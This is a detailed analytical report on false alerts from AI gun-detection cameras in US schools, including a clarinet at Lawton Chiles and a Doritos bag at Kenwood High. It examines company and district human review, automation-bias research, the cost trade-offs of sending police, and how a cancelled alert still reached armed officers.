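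The school went into a "code red" lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms but could not find the man or hear any commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the boy with his clarinet. The boy said he hadn't known he was holding it in a way that would trigger an alert. The police took no further action.

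Accounts differ on what prompted the correction. The Post attributed it to a closer look at the image police had received, while WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* attributed it to a further review of the school's security cameras. If the original image was enough to identify the clarinet, examining it more slowly before sending the alert might have prevented the search. If identifying the clarinet required other footage, the reviewers' main problem was that they had too little to look at.

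### The principal's letter

The principal, Melissa Laudani, wrote to families that a student had held a musical instrument "as if it were a weapon", which triggered the code red. She asked them to speak with their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on a school campus", according to WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025). She mentioned an automated system but not the people who had approved its alert. The Oviedo police called the code red a precaution and said the children "were never in any danger".

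Laudani's request implied that the boy had been pretending, which doesn't fit what he told the police. Even if he was pretending, warning families is a weak safeguard, because a child who doesn't notice how he is carrying a clarinet can't correct it, and students carry long, dark objects to band practice every day.

Kylee Ciullo, a parent, complained instead that the letter left out the costume. She told WKMG that people were joking that a tuba would bring the school to a halt. "It wasn't a child in street clothes," she said. She believed that ZeroEyes had done its job, and the superintendent wrote to her that the safety system had worked as intended. The costume does make the mistake easier to understand. But Ciullo also argued that the event must have been serious because "a professional thought the school should go into lockdown", which assumes that the professional judged the picture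 well, and that is in dispute.

### An earlier false alert in Texas

ZeroEyes reviewers had approved a false alert before, in October 2023, when Brazoswood High School in Clute, Texas, locked down as students were arriving in the morning. The police chief of the school's district, Brazosport, had said that with the system he no longer had to worry about whether anyone was watching the cameras.

The image showed a student outside the building. In KPRC's *Brazoswood High false active shooter lockdown prompts concerns*, ZeroEyes's chief customer officer, Dustin Brooks, said the company's analysts "erred on the side of safety" and judged that it showed a rifle. He blamed brush, shadows and a ditch in the background, and an arm positioned as if holding an assault rifle. ZeroEyes passed the image to school officials, who decided to lock down the school.

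The district said that in the months since installation, the reviewers had dismissed other images of potential weapons before alerts reached its officials, and that this was the first lockdown. It did not say how many images they had dismissed, so the share of false detections they approved is unknown.

In both cases the person's pose seems to have persuaded the reviewers, and it probably influenced the software too. Brooks named the arm position as a cause, and ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo later defended the clarinet alert by describing the boy's stance. A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence, because a reviewer who gives weight to the same raised arm in the same still picture will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

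### How ZeroEyes reviews an image

Alaimo told The Post that the company hires people with military or police experience who are "calm under pressure" and "very good at identifying guns". An undated ZeroEyes job advertisement lists military, police, dispatch or call center experience as preferred rather than required. According to the advertisement, analysts work four ten-hour shifts a week in Pennsylvania or Hawaii, may evaluate "hundreds to thousands of still images per shift", and must stay accurate "across repetitive tasks".

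An analyst who reviewed 1,000 images in a ten-hour shift would have an average of 36 seconds for each, or 12 seconds at 3,000 images. But the images don't arrive evenly. Tim Sulzer, ZeroEyes's chief technology officer, told The Deep View, a technology podcast, that most false positives at schools come in the roughly five minutes of each hour when students walk between classes. The company has more staff on duty during the day for this reason.

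Sulzer said the analysts have to make "split-second decisions" and cannot see live video, which the company withholds to protect privacy. They work from the frames the software flags. ZeroEyes (2026) says in its brochure that they also review other camera angles "if available". An analyst is supposed to determine whether the gun is real, how the person is behaving, and the risk to others in as little as three to five seconds.

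Other companies give their reviewers more than a single frame. Education Week (2025) reported that Omnilert includes a short video clip with each alert and that reviewers at VOLT, another school camera company, watch a few seconds from before and after the flagged moment. A clip from Lawton Chiles might have shown the boy lower the clarinet or turn it toward the camera. It would also have given company staff more footage of children than a single frame does, but much less than a live feed.

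A reviewer in another state also lacks local knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attacker in ten wears military clothing, compared with one student in 1,000 on an ordinary day. Seeing camouflage should then multiply the odds that the person is an attacker by 100. If one student in 50 dresses as a soldier for a dress-up day, it should multiply the odds by only five. A costume that looks like strong evidence to a reviewer in Pennsylvania could therefore mean very little to someone in the school office.

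Sulzer nevertheless said that, thanks to human review, customers "will never receive a false positive". Brazoswood and Lawton Chiles both received one.

Analysts also have to assess toy guns. Sulzer said that some airsoft rifles, which fire plastic pellets, are almost indistinguishable from real ones, and that the company has to treat a gun as real when it can't tell. Some customers want to be told about toy guns and others don't. He also said that the system detects dozens of guns a day, while the company's published total of confirmed detections works out to about one a day. Toys, training rifles and police officers' own weapons may account for much of the difference.

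The system depends on each stage catching errors that the previous one let through. According to an article from Tyndall Air Force Base about its use of ZeroEyes, the software sends an alert if something "even remotely resembles a gun" and leaves people to sort out the false alarms. That is reasonable if the reviewers are strict. If they also forward doubtful images because the police can check, an armed officer has to determine at the school whether the object is a gun.

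### Alaimo's defense and the objections to it

"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Alaimo told The Post. He said the boy had appeared to aim the clarinet at a door and strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", and that it was better to send the police than not to.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the review itself is unreliable. If a computer flags a gun and warns that seconds may be critical, he said, a reviewer "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Amanda Klinger, director of operations at the Educator's School Safety Network, a consulting organization, warned of "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alarms seriously, and of the danger when armed police enter a school looking for a shooter. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, called such systems "unproven technologies" marketed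 as providing certainty. ZeroEyes employed him briefly in 2023 and then fired him.

Alaimo and Marlow both expect a reviewer in doubt to report a gun, but Alaimo considers this the right policy and Marlow considers it a weakness in the safeguard. Experiments can help establish whether reviewers do this, but whether they should depends on how much harm false alarms and missed guns cause.

### Do reviewers lean toward reporting a gun?

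Marlow was describing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the visible evidence contradicts it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people on 78 pairs of face photographs. Each pair appeared for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first decided whether the photographs showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

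The system's advice improved accuracy overall, most when people had the least time. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy fell at all three speeds because some people abandoned correct answers. Only six pairs came with wrong advice, and an earlier version of the experiment with an easier set of faces found no statistically significant effect.

A green box always marks a suspected gun, so this kind of bias would lead a reviewer to approve too many alerts. The effect may be weaker at ZeroEyes than in the experiment, because Hua and colleagues' participants had good reason to trust the system, while an analyst who dismisses hundreds of images in a shift learns that the box is usually wrong.

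In an airport screening experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices examine X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. In half of the trials, an automated aid indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and in each set of 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

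The published averages imply that people wrongly reported a threat in about 17% of harmless bags with the aid and 13% without it. They found about 90% of the weapons either way. The aid therefore increased false alarms without helping people find more weapons, which supports Marlow's concern.

His point about time pressure has less support. Participants who had ten seconds for each bag were 90.4% accurate, while those who had five were 83.7% accurate, and most of the difference came from missed weapons. Hurried people leaned toward "no threat", the opposite of what Marlow predicted. This may be partly because the experiment counted a late answer as "no threat". A company that tells its analysts to send the alert when in doubt could get the opposite result. There was also no sign that hurried people depended more on the aid.

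The rarity of guns could also make reviewers miss them. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

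Hiring veterans probably doesn't solve this problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that airport screeners and radiologists are also susceptible. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more rare targets. It inserted short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. It also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. ZeroEyes analysts regularly see toy guns and training rifles, which may have a similar effect.

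A gun reviewer's task differs from most of these searches because the software has already marked the object, and the reviewer only has to decide whether it counts as a gun. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on this kind of sorting, in which people judged ambiguous items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people who received no feedback began to include more borderline items in it, while those who received feedback became stricter.

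ZeroEyes analysts who mistake a clarinet for a gun and send police will probably hear about it the same day, but they may never find out that they dismissed a real pistol if its owner never fires it. This uneven feedback should gradually make them more reluctant to report guns, while the company's policy encourages them to report more.

These experiments support Marlow's claim that a machine's suggestion can sway the person checking it. They don't establish that analysts lean toward "gun" overall, because rare targets and time pressure mostly made people miss targets. None of the experiments tested professional gun reviewers. ZeroEyes could measure which way its analysts lean by mixing images with known answers into the normal stream and recording how often they approve harmless objects and dismiss real guns.

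### When is it better to send the police?

Alaimo's defense can be expressed as a rule about expected costs. Let p be the probability that the object is a gun, F the cost of a mistaken dispatch, and M the cost of a missed gun. Sending the police costs F if there is no gun, or (1 − p)F on average. Not sending them costs M if there is a gun, or pM on average. Sending them has the lower expected cost when:

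(1 − p)F < pM

which is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The cut-off depends only on how much worse a missed gun is than a mistaken dispatch.

| Cost of a missed gun, compared with a mistaken dispatch | Send police if the chance of a gun is above | Mistaken dispatches per real gun at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1,000 |

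If missing a gun is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the police should respond whenever the chance of a gun exceeds about one in 1,000. An image of someone in a tactical vest apparently aiming a rifle at a door could easily meet that standard, even if it was much more likely to show something harmless. Alaimo has a good case if that assumption holds. The discovery that the object was a clarinet doesn't refute it, because the decision could still have been right given what the reviewer could see.

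The same ratio would also justify far more dispatches than any school would tolerate. In the earlier example of a district with 7,000 cameras, a detector that wrongly flagged one frame in 100 million had a precision of about 0.2% before any human review. That is above the 0.1% cut-off, so police would respond to all 455 detections in the year to find one gun, and the company could do without its reviewers. Either a missed gun is less than 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken dispatch, or each mistaken dispatch does more harm as they become more frequent.

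Both are plausible. M should include only the harm that sending the police would prevent, averaged over all the real guns that reviewers see. Most of those guns are not about to be used in a massacre. Sulzer told The Deep View that ZeroEyes had not yet had the "stereotypical" detection of someone entering a school to commit a mass shooting. Suppose that failing to respond to an attacker is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken dispatch, but only one real gun in 100 belongs to an attacker. If missing the other 99 did no harm, M would be ten times F and the cut-off would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. A reasonable cut-off would be lower than 9%, because a gun in a student's hand is dangerous even if nobody plans an attack, but it could still be well above 0.1%.

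### The costs of a mistaken dispatch

F is much more than the cost of sending a patrol car. At Brazoswood, a father told KPRC that his daughter had texted him that she was hiding and that "everybody was scared". The students in the Lawton Chiles band room were hiding from a gunman who did not exist. Neither account includes how long the fear lasted or how many children felt it, but a lockdown involves every student in the building, even though the police may only need to question one.

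Lockdowns can also cause injuries. In September 2022, several people rushed to Jefferson High School in San Antonio after an unfounded report of a shooting, and one parent was injured in the confusion, according to KSAT's *Chaos erupts outside Jefferson High School following false report of shooting* (2022). That incident did not involve AI. Amy Klinger, a co-founder of the Educator's School Safety Network, told Education Week (2022) that false alarms leave "people scrambling to find their kids". F also has to include the small chance that an officer shoots someone by mistake.

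Alarm fatigue makes F depend on earlier false alarms. The Brazoswood father compared the false alarm to "the boy who cried wolf". If students and teachers respond more slowly after several false alarms, each mistaken dispatch adds to the harm a later attack could do. The simple rule does not account for this because it treats every alert as a separate decision.

*Trusted by Design* (2025), a ZeroEyes sales sheet prepared six days before the clarinet alert, warns that mistaken alarms, like missed guns, can "cause chaos" and endanger lives. Alaimo justified the company's policy by citing what superintendents and police chiefs want. Those officials would be blamed for a missed gun, but much of the harm from a false alert falls on students and parents, so a school board that wanted a realistic value for F would have to ask them too.

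### Taking longer to check, or sending a milder response

The rule also assumes that the reviewer must choose between sending the police now and doing nothing. A reviewer could instead take ten more seconds. Suppose that this would clear half of the harmless objects and no real guns, and let D be the harm that the delay causes if the gun is real. Checking first is better when:

pD < (1 − p)F ÷ 2

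If p is 1%, the extra check is worthwhile as long as D is less than 49.5 times F. Even if missing a gun does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken dispatch, the delay could cause nearly 5% of that harm and the check would still be worthwhile. If p is 10%, the limit falls to 4.5 times F, or less than 0.5% of the harm of missing a gun. The less likely an object is to be a gun, the more sense it makes to keep looking. Under a policy of sending the alert on "a fraction of a doubt", reviewers send the alert for those unlikely objects instead of looking further.

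The calculation is sensitive to mistakes in the second look. If the second look wrongly cleared one real gun in 100, checking would add harm equal to ten times F, on average, whenever a gun was present. Checking would still be worthwhile if the probability of a gun were 1% and the delay itself did little harm, but not if the probability were 10%.

A phone call to the school could often settle whether an image shows a real threat. Sulzer said ZeroEyes already calls customers about images it believes are not threatening, because it is easy. Someone in the Lawton Chiles office could have told the company that it was a dress-up day. A school could also lock its outside doors and keep students in their classrooms while a staff member or school resource officer checked the hallway, without telling everyone that there was a gunman. This would be slower than a full response if the gun were real,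 and it could endanger whoever went to look.

Giving the school a choice doesn't guarantee a milder response. Officials at Brazoswood received the image and chose a lockdown, perhaps because the company's analysts had told them it showed a rifle. An alert that conveyed the analyst's doubt would have given officials more reason to check first. The officer at Lawton Chiles learned of the doubt only during the search, when a dispatcher relayed it.

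## A cancelled alert that still brought armed police: Kenwood High School, 2025

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, three officials decided that there was no gun before anyone had called the police. Armed officers still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old named Taki Allen. At Lawton Chiles, by contrast, the police were already searching the building when someone realized that the supposed rifle was a clarinet.

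### From the alert to the first officer

On Monday, October 20, 2025, Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. Eight days later, Baltimore County Public Schools published a timeline in a joint statement with the county police and Councilman Julian Jones.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review | |
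| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three officials review the alert and cancel it | 0 |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct | 11 |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | 17 |

The three officials were the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a county police representative whose title was Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator. Someone at the police department therefore knew at 7:06 that the alert was false.

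These times come from the district, but the students' lawyers give similar ones. *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, puts the cancellation within two minutes of the alert and the principal's message more than ten minutes after that.

### What the students described

That week, Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of Cool Ranch Doritos and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, several officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car to search him, then made him sit on the curb. He told the television station WBAL, "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

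All four students sued a year later. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes their complaint, which describes at least six police cruisers and eight officers, several with guns drawn, who ran toward the boys yelling. According to the complaint, officers ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and the backpacks of the three boys other than Allen. They asked Allen whether he had a gun, and he said no. After the search, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem".

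These accounts disagree on some details. Allen recalled "like eight cop cars", while his grandfather, Lamont Davis, spoke of eight guns pointed at a 16-year-old. The complaint describes eight officers, only some of whom had drawn their guns. People may have applied the number eight to different things as they retold the story. Nobody seriously disputes that officers drew their guns. The police released body-camera footage the following weekend, and WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* described officers rushing to the scene with guns drawn.

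The first news reports described one handcuffed student, but the complaint alleges that officers handcuffed four. In the school's first letter to parents, the principal, Kate Smith, referred to "the individual that was searched" and "the other students who witnessed the incident". If the complaint is accurate, the letter omitted that police had also handcuffed three of those other students.

The bag's location is also uncertain. Allen told The Banner that he had put it in his pocket, but told WBAL that the officers found it on the ground where he had been standing. Knowing where it was could help establish what the camera recorded, but would not change whether the stop was a mistake.

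The police department said its officers responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon" and acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

In the first week, Allen said he still felt comfortable going to school but would now wait inside for his ride. He didn't want the police to stop anyone else "because they want to eat". By late November he was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner. Davis's wife, whose first child died of a shotgun wound, could not talk about the incident without crying. Much less is public about how it affected the other three students, whom their lawyers identify as Osa, Keith and Devon.

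### The image that passed the company's review

Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points". At Kenwood, the first two were the detector's mistake and the company reviewers' failure to catch it.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints about the system, including claims of racial bias. It found no evidence of bias and submitted its report to the superintendent in November 2025. Investigators described Allen as holding an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers" at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. That description fits their finding that the software reacted to his hand movements and not just to the bag, and Allen's statement that he put the bag in his pocket when he finished eating. It fits less well with his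 statement to WBAL that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", though he may have been describing a different moment.

The detection was false whether the bag or the hand contributed more to it. Knowing which did would help engineers retrain the detector.

Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the image. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesman, told The Baltimore Banner that because the image "closely resembled a gun being held", they verified it and forwarded it "within seconds", along with a short video and the camera's location. He blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen held it. Matthews reported that, according to the students' lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Where guns are rare, such a score can greatly overstate the true chance.

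Mitchell also said that even most people who knew the truth would think the image showed a gun. But Allen, who was shown the image by police, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

The district's reviewers provide some evidence against Mitchell, because they canceled the alert within two minutes. They may have identified the bag in the same image that the company's staff had approved, in which case the company's staff should have caught it too. They may instead have relied on the video clip, but Omnilert says its own reviewers also get one. Or they may have checked another camera or known that the football team was waiting outside, which would make the company's mistake more excusable. The district has said only that its staff confirmed there was no weapon. Knowing how they confirmed it would show what the company's review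 lacked.

The district's statement describes Omnilert's software generating an alert and district safety staff immediately reviewing it, but leaves out the company's reviewers. The county budgets $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, according to Matthews. Parents who read only the statement would not know that the county was paying for an earlier human check, or that this check had failed.

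### Fifteen recipients

The inspector general found that the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Under the district's procedure, only its safety department can validate an alert and ask the police to respond. If the three officials who canceled the alert were among the 15, the other 12 received a picture of an apparent gunman but had no formal role in deciding how to respond.

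Each of them could restart a response that the reviewers had stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district cancels 1,000 alerts a year, that 12 such people receive each one, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling for help:

1,000 × 12 × 0.0001 = 1.2 mistaken calls a year

Reducing the 12 to three would lower the figure to 0.3, or about one mistaken call every three years, without anyone having to be more careful.

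Sending an alert to several people protects against one of them being asleep or in a meeting, but only if the others can act on it. If three reviewers each miss one alert in ten, and their absences are unrelated, all three will miss only one alert in 1,000. Adding a principal who isn't allowed to validate alerts doesn't improve that rate.

A principal has other reasons to want the alert, since she may need to lock the doors or bring a team in from the field if the gun is real. But her school would lose little by waiting for the district's decision if the reviewers were as fast as those at Kenwood, who took two minutes at most. Relying on the principal as a backup way to reach the police was also slow. If the gun had been real and the safety department had called the police at 7:06, officers with the same six-minute response time could have arrived at 7:12. Officers actually arrived at 7:23,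 after the call that began with Smith.

In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert alerts go only to the district's security team, which reviews them before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," said Jason Stoddard, the district's safety director, who chairs the National Council of School Safety Directors. He told The Banner that limiting the number of people who see an alert can prevent miscommunication. His team can usually send a principal a picture, ask who the student is, and call the parents if the object was a toy.

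Stoddard said his district had had no false positives. He was evidently not counting toy weapons, which he also described handling, although in this report an alert about a toy is false if it reaches a school official. He knew of nothing like Kenwood in his own schools, which is stronger evidence, and called the incident "highly unusual". Baltimore County's spokeswoman, Gboyinde Onijala, pointed out that her district has far more students. A larger district has more alerts to review, which might justify more reviewers but is not an obvious reason to send alerts to principals.

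### How the principal missed the cancellation

Smith received the alert as a text message. According to the inspector general's account in The Baltimore Banner, she tapped a link in it, watched the video, and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text. Investigators concluded that someone who enlarged the picture on a phone to examine the hand might not notice the cancellation.

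This is a poor way to deliver a correction. The alert prompts the recipient to look closely at a small object, which on a phone means enlarging the picture until it fills the screen. The message that there is no gun then appears somewhere else, and the enlarged picture doesn't show that its status has changed. A principal who studies the picture more carefully is therefore more likely to miss the correction.

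Zooming in explains how Smith could have missed the message as it arrived, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 11 minutes between the cancellation and her report to the resource officer. If she opened the alert immediately, she must have gone those 11 minutes without noticing a new text. If she opened it shortly before 7:17, the cancellation was probably already on her phone, and how the phone sorted and displayed the messages may have mattered more than the zoom. Nobody has published when she opened the link, though the phone's records or Omnilert's might show it.

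Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and spoken with police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyers allege that she sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active.

Both accounts may be true. Smith could have tried to reach the safety office, failed, and passed on the picture anyway. If so, she at least tried to contact the office directly, as the district now tells administrators to do. That instruction works only if someone answers, and the office had finished with the alert at 7:06 p.m. and may not have been expecting a call about it at 7:15.

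If the lawyers are right about the screenshot, it made the mistake harder to reverse. A live alert can show someone who opens it late that it has been canceled, but a screenshot does not update. Anyone who received Smith's picture would have seen an apparent gun and an alert that looked current, and could not have told from the picture that three officials had rejected the alert.

The district had trouble explaining what Smith should have done. Onijala, its spokeswoman, first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. By Thursday of that week, she was saying that administrators should work directly with central office security staff. The following week's joint statement set out the rule that principals receive alerts only for information. Onijala misstated the procedure even though she had time to look it up, so it is not surprising that Smith got it wrong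 while she believed that someone outside her school had a gun.

### From the resource officer to the patrol cars

The school resource officer could have stopped the response with one call to the safety office or to the police department's representative, who had helped cancel the alert. Instead, the officer contacted the local precinct because, according to the district, the report came after school hours. The police department later promised to remind all resource officers of "after-hours procedures". The joint statement does not describe those procedures, so it is unclear whether the officer violated them or the procedures themselves were flawed.

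Accounts also differ on what the officer passed on. The district described a phone call to the precinct, while the students' lawyers say the officer forwarded the image that the principal had sent. Someone at the precinct could have questioned the image if it was forwarded, but with only a spoken report, the precinct had to rely on the officer's description of a picture that the principal had probably examined on a phone.

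By the time the officers arrived, they were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description didn't mention that a camera had flagged an object resembling a gun, or that three people had decided it wasn't one. Those details might have made the officers more cautious about the report. At least one officer knew or learned during the stop that the report came from Omnilert, since he said so after the search, but he may not have known that the alert was no longer active.

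At Lawton Chiles, a dispatcher had passed a correction to the officer during the search. At Kenwood, no correction reached the officers before they drew their guns, although one already existed and there were six minutes to send it. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved, which can create danger. The school system can cancel a notification in Omnilert's software, but that does not cancel a call to a police precinct.

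This limits the police department's defense of its officers. They may have acted on the information they had, but the department had more, because its representative had reviewed the alert and nine other employees had probably received it. It is unclear whether those nine also received the cancellation. If they did, up to ten people in the department had the information that would have kept the patrol cars away, but there was no procedure for passing it to the precinct that sent them.

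### Training without attendance records

District officials told the inspector general that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the system went live. Investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and given no individual training, although staff could take an internal online course.

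Missing logs don't prove that the training never happened. Smith may have attended a session in 2023 and forgotten the details, since most alerts would never have required her to do anything. But the district's defense was that it had sound protocols which staff needed to follow, so it needs evidence that it taught staff those protocols. The students' complaint goes further, alleging that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). That overstates the case, because the district did have a review process, and it worked on the evening of October 20 until someone outside that process reported the alert again.

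Training is also a weak remedy for this mistake. It can teach a principal to call the safety office, but Smith also needed to know that the alert was no longer active. To learn that, even a perfectly trained principal would have had to find a text message that the system's design made easy to miss.

### The inspector general's recommendations

The inspector general made three main recommendations. The district's safety department should review how many people receive alerts. Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district should train executive staff and the county police on its alert protocols biannually.

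The first two address the causes more directly than the third. A shorter list would mean fewer people could revive a canceled alert. The app could help if it shows the cancellation on the same screen as the picture and keeps it there when someone zooms in. Moving the same two messages from a phone's texts into an app would help much less, and people can take screenshots of an app too.

The inspector general's training recommendation covers "executive staff" but not principals, and a principal passed on the canceled alert. The district partly filled this gap by retraining all administrators in November 2025. But it promised reminders in its annual safety training, which is half as often as recommended if the inspector general used "biannual" to mean twice a year.

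The district had until January 9, 2026, to reply formally. It told WMAR that it would adopt the recommendations and that "implementation is underway". It listed retraining for administrators and police, the annual reminders, and a reminder to resource officers about after-hours procedures. These measures ask people to behave differently but do not change who receives an alert or how a cancellation appears on a phone. Matthews's article of November 2026 also mentions the recommendations and the promises of more training, but no completed change to the alerts themselves. The students are asking the court to bar the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

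In the first week, Jones called for a comprehensive evaluation of the system, but in the joint statement he commended both agencies and agreed that annual retraining was needed. Superintendent Myriam Rogers rejected a comprehensive evaluation, saying that she and her staff regularly reviewed the system. In neighboring Baltimore City, Councilman Mark Conway proposed a resolution on oversight of such systems, Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun, even though the city's schools use a different company's product.

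### "The process functioned as intended"

Omnilert expressed regret and conceded that the alert was a false positive. It told CNN that "the process functioned as intended: to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification". According to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, Rogers said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", because administrators and safety officers received an alert and then checked it.

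Both statements concern the two minutes from 7:04 to 7:06. The claim is true of the district's reviewers, who received an alert on a Monday evening, looked at it quickly and reached the right answer. This counts against the argument that human review is worthless.

Whether the company's reviewers verified the image depends on what "verification" means. They did if it only means that a person looks at each image before it goes out. Most people would take it to mean that the person establishes whether the object is a gun, and in that sense the verification failed. Omnilert could reply that its reviewers are supposed to forward doubtful images and let the district decide. That is a reasonable division of labor, but then the company should not call such an image "verified", as Mitchell did, because a principal who reads that word has reason to think someone has already confirmed the gun.

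The detector is held to the weakest standard. Omnilert designed it to flag objects that resemble firearms, and it flagged one. By that standard, nearly any false detection, such as flagging a clarinet or a broomstick, would count as the software working properly.

Neither statement covers the cancellation message, the principal's report, the resource officer's call or the dispatch of the police. Omnilert can fairly say that it doesn't control what a principal sends to a police officer. It has less of an excuse for the cancellation message, since its product delivers cancellations as well as alerts. The inspector general found that the way cancellations appeared on a phone could cause people to miss them. The district chose the recipients and wrote the procedure, so it can't treat those failures as outside the system either. The district's statement says the system's purpose is to keep students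 safe, so the relevant result is what happened to Allen and his friends at 7:23.

Mitchell said that the incident was resolved "within moments". That was true within Omnilert's software, since the district reported that "no further action was taken in the Omnilert system" after the cancellation. If a district measured the system's performance only from those entries, it would record the evening of October 20 as a false alert that its reviewers caught in two minutes, with no police response.

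## Two years of alerts in Baltimore County: error rates and racial bias

The inspector general who investigated the Kenwood stop also examined the system's performance across the county. Matthews reported two of the results in an article that Newsweek says its staff produced with an AI assistant. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert then forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police.

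### From 10,000 flagged objects to a few police calls

For every 10,000 objects that the software flagged, these percentages give:

10,000 × 4% = 400 alerts forwarded to the district

400 × 1% = 4, so fewer than 4 alerts that required a call to the police

Omnilert dismissed 24 flagged objects for each one it forwarded. Without this screening, the district's own reviewers would have had 25 times as many images to check. But removing 96% of the objects can multiply precision by 25 at most, and guns were so rare that fewer than 1% of the forwarded objects warranted a police call, compared with fewer than 0.04% of all flagged objects.

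Matthews attributes the 96% to Omnilert's "monitoring system", which could include automatic filtering as well as the company's staff. If so, the staff themselves dismissed less than 96%.

The students' complaint contrasts the county's results with Omnilert's marketing. It quotes a company claim that the product can tell a gun from harmless items such as phones, tools and office equipment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). If that claim describes the software alone, it is hard to reconcile with a 96% dismissal rate. Omnilert could reply that customers buy the software and the reviewers together, but at Kenwood the two together failed to distinguish a bag of chips from a gun.

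### Were more than 99% of the alerts false?

The complaint says, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figure, as Matthews reported it, measures how many alerts required police notification. The two figures match only if every alert that didn't require police notification was false. Matthews pointed out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that warranted a closer look.

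Neither exception helps Omnilert much. A replica is not a gun, so an alert about one is still strictly false, although the district would want it. A spokeswoman told The Baltimore Banner that the school system had warned people not to bring weapon lookalikes to campus. The exception for objects that merely deserved a look would probably cover Allen's bag of chips.

An alert can be correct without giving anyone a reason to call the police, such as when a police officer is holding the gun. Omnilert's software correctly flagged officers' guns at Antioch High School. If many of Baltimore County's alerts were like that, the true share of false alerts could be well below 99%.

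Almost any other real gun on a school camera would have required a police call. So if the district's reviewers judged the images correctly, fewer than 1% of the alerts involved a gun carried by someone who shouldn't have had one. This claim is narrower than the lawsuit's, but nearly as damaging for Omnilert. If the reviewers mistakenly canceled an alert about a student's pistol, however, that alert would probably count among those that didn't require the police.

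### The false alert at Parkville High School

On the evening of Friday, November 7, 2025, a false Omnilert alert brought county police to Parkville High School, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff moved students while officers searched the school. The students went to a supervised area, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. Officers found no weapon, and normal activities resumed. The alert came 18 days after the Kenwood stop and two days after a staff meeting on safety updates.

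Under the district's procedure, safety staff notify the police only after validating an alert, so they presumably validated the one at Parkville. If so, it was among the fewer than 1% of alerts that required the police, although officers found no gun. Alternatively, someone outside the safety department may have called the police, as happened at Kenwood.

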